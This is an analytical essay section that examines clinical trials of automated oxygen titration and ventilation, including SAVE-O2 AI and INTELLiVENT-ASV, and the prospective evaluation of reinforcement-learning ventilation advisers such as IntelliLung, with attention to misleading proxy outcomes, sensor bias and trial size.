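A randomised trial can reveal harm from any cause, even an unforeseen one, if it measures the right outcome in enough patients. It won't necessarily identify the cause. If a learned policy did worse than usual care, the reward, the records or the algorithm could be responsible. Comparing two policies that differed only in their rewards would isolate the effect of the objective, but investigators would first need good evidence that both were safe.

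### The oxygen titration trial

A randomised trial can also succeed on a proxy and leave the important question unanswered. A recent example is SAVE-O2 AI, the 300-patient trial of automatic oxygen flow, which Douin, Rice and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 3 August 2026. The O2matic PRO100 device controlled the flow for up to 72 hours, and none of the patients was on a ventilator.

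Time within the target range of 90 to 96% rose from 63% under manual care to 85% with the device, an adjusted gain of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 25). Most of the gain came from avoiding excess oxygen. Time above 96% fell from 29.1% to 9.2%, while time below 88% fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%.

HealthDay (2026) reported that the device was "potentially speeding their recovery". The clinical results, which Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) sets out in full, don't show that:

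| Outcome | Automated | Manual | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure by day 28 | 9% | 7% | Hazard ratio 1.42 (0.63 to 3.17) |
| Death in hospital by day 28 | 2.6% | 3.4% | Hazard ratio 1.03 (0.22 to 4.84) |
| Median time to breathing room air | 1.05 days | 1.15 days | Hazard ratio 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Median days out of hospital, of 28 | 23 | 22 | Odds ratio 1.31 (0.88 to 1.95) |

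The most encouraging figure is a median hospital stay of 5.2 days with the device and 5.8 without, which Douin, the lead investigator, reports without a confidence interval in the slides *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*. The trial was far too small to rule out either a useful benefit or serious harm. With nine deaths in all, it provides almost no evidence about survival.

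The size of the gain also depended on which sensor was used. Every patient wore two oximeters, one belonging to the device and one to the hospital. The gain was 28 points by the device's sensor and 14 by the hospital's. A controller keeps its own sensor's reading in range even when that reading is wrong, which favors the device when the same sensor is used to judge it. Staff in the manual group presumably worked from the hospital's sensor, which would favor their results in the same way, so the true gain may lie between the two figures. Critical Care Reviews also describes a patient who had a nosebleed after a poor signal during sleep led the device to raise the flow to 15 L/min.

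Larger trials offer better evidence on recovery. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (2026), randomised 1,082 extremely premature babies to automated or manual control of FiO2. Earlier studies had shown that automated control keeps such babies in their target range for longer. Death or one of three serious complications occurred in 39% of the automated group and 41% of the manual group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial stopped early because recruitment was slow, and its confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit. Premature babies also face risks from oxygen that adults don't, such as damage to the retina.

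In adults on ventilators, time in the target saturation range can be a misleading objective. *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026) compared automated and manual control of FiO2 in 195 trauma and surgical patients, with a target saturation of 92 to 96%. The automated group spent slightly less time in range, a median of 30.1% against 36.8%, but saturation fell below 88% in 22% of those patients, compared with 38% under manual control. A reward of one point per hour in range would therefore have favoured manual control, although more patients under manual control had a dangerously low reading. The difference in low readings was only modestly significant (P = 0.04) and needs to be replicated.

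The large trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV fits this pattern. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* reports that automation did not improve ventilator-free days. Severe hypoxaemia and hypercapnia were less frequent with automation, as were rescue treatments such as turning patients face down, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

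All of these devices could still be worth having, because they save staff work and the trials found no sign of serious harm. That is a reasonable case for a machine that does what nurses already do, but it only weakly supports a learned policy meant to improve outcomes by departing from ordinary care.

### How far learned systems have got

*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed reinforcement learning across intensive care and assessed how close each system was to clinical use. According to Yu and colleagues, the review found that every system relied on retrospective evaluation. VentPilot, published more than two years later, was also evaluated retrospectively, using FQE and a weighted comparison of past patients.

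In their 2025 preprint, Yousuf and colleagues announced a prospective IntelliLung study in Germany, Spain and Poland. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the study's registry entry, which gives a start date of 25 May 2025. When the entry was updated in April 2026, Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, but Genoa and Madrid were not yet. The study is due to finish in December 2027, and no results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

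According to ESAIC, the European anaesthesiology society, the study will track ventilator-free days and survival as well as agreement with clinicians. Clinicians won't see the recommendations, so the patient outcomes will reflect the clinicians' own settings. If patients whose care happens to match the recommendations do better, it could be because they were easier to treat, as with VentPilot.

The study also excludes anyone expected to die within 48 hours. This is normal practice, but it removes many of the patients for whom IntelliLung's published reward is most doubtful, so even perfect agreement among the rest would not show that the reward ranks early deaths correctly.

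A later trial will have to test whether the advice helps. CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, the European Commission's summary of the project's first 18 months, leaves comparison with standard practice to future projects. A later CORDIS summary, which runs to August 2025, reports that recruitment had begun at the lead site but mentions no such trial.

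A trial of that kind would be slow. The INTELLiVENT-ASV investigators took almost five years to randomise 1,514 patients in seven intensive care units. At that pace, enrolling the 40,000 or so patients needed to detect a one-point difference in mortality would take more than a century. Mega-ROX has enrolled that many by using 137 units and a very simple treatment, an oxygen target that staff can follow with their existing equipment. A learned adviser needs a live data connection in every hospital, and its developers will want to retrain it long before the trial ends.
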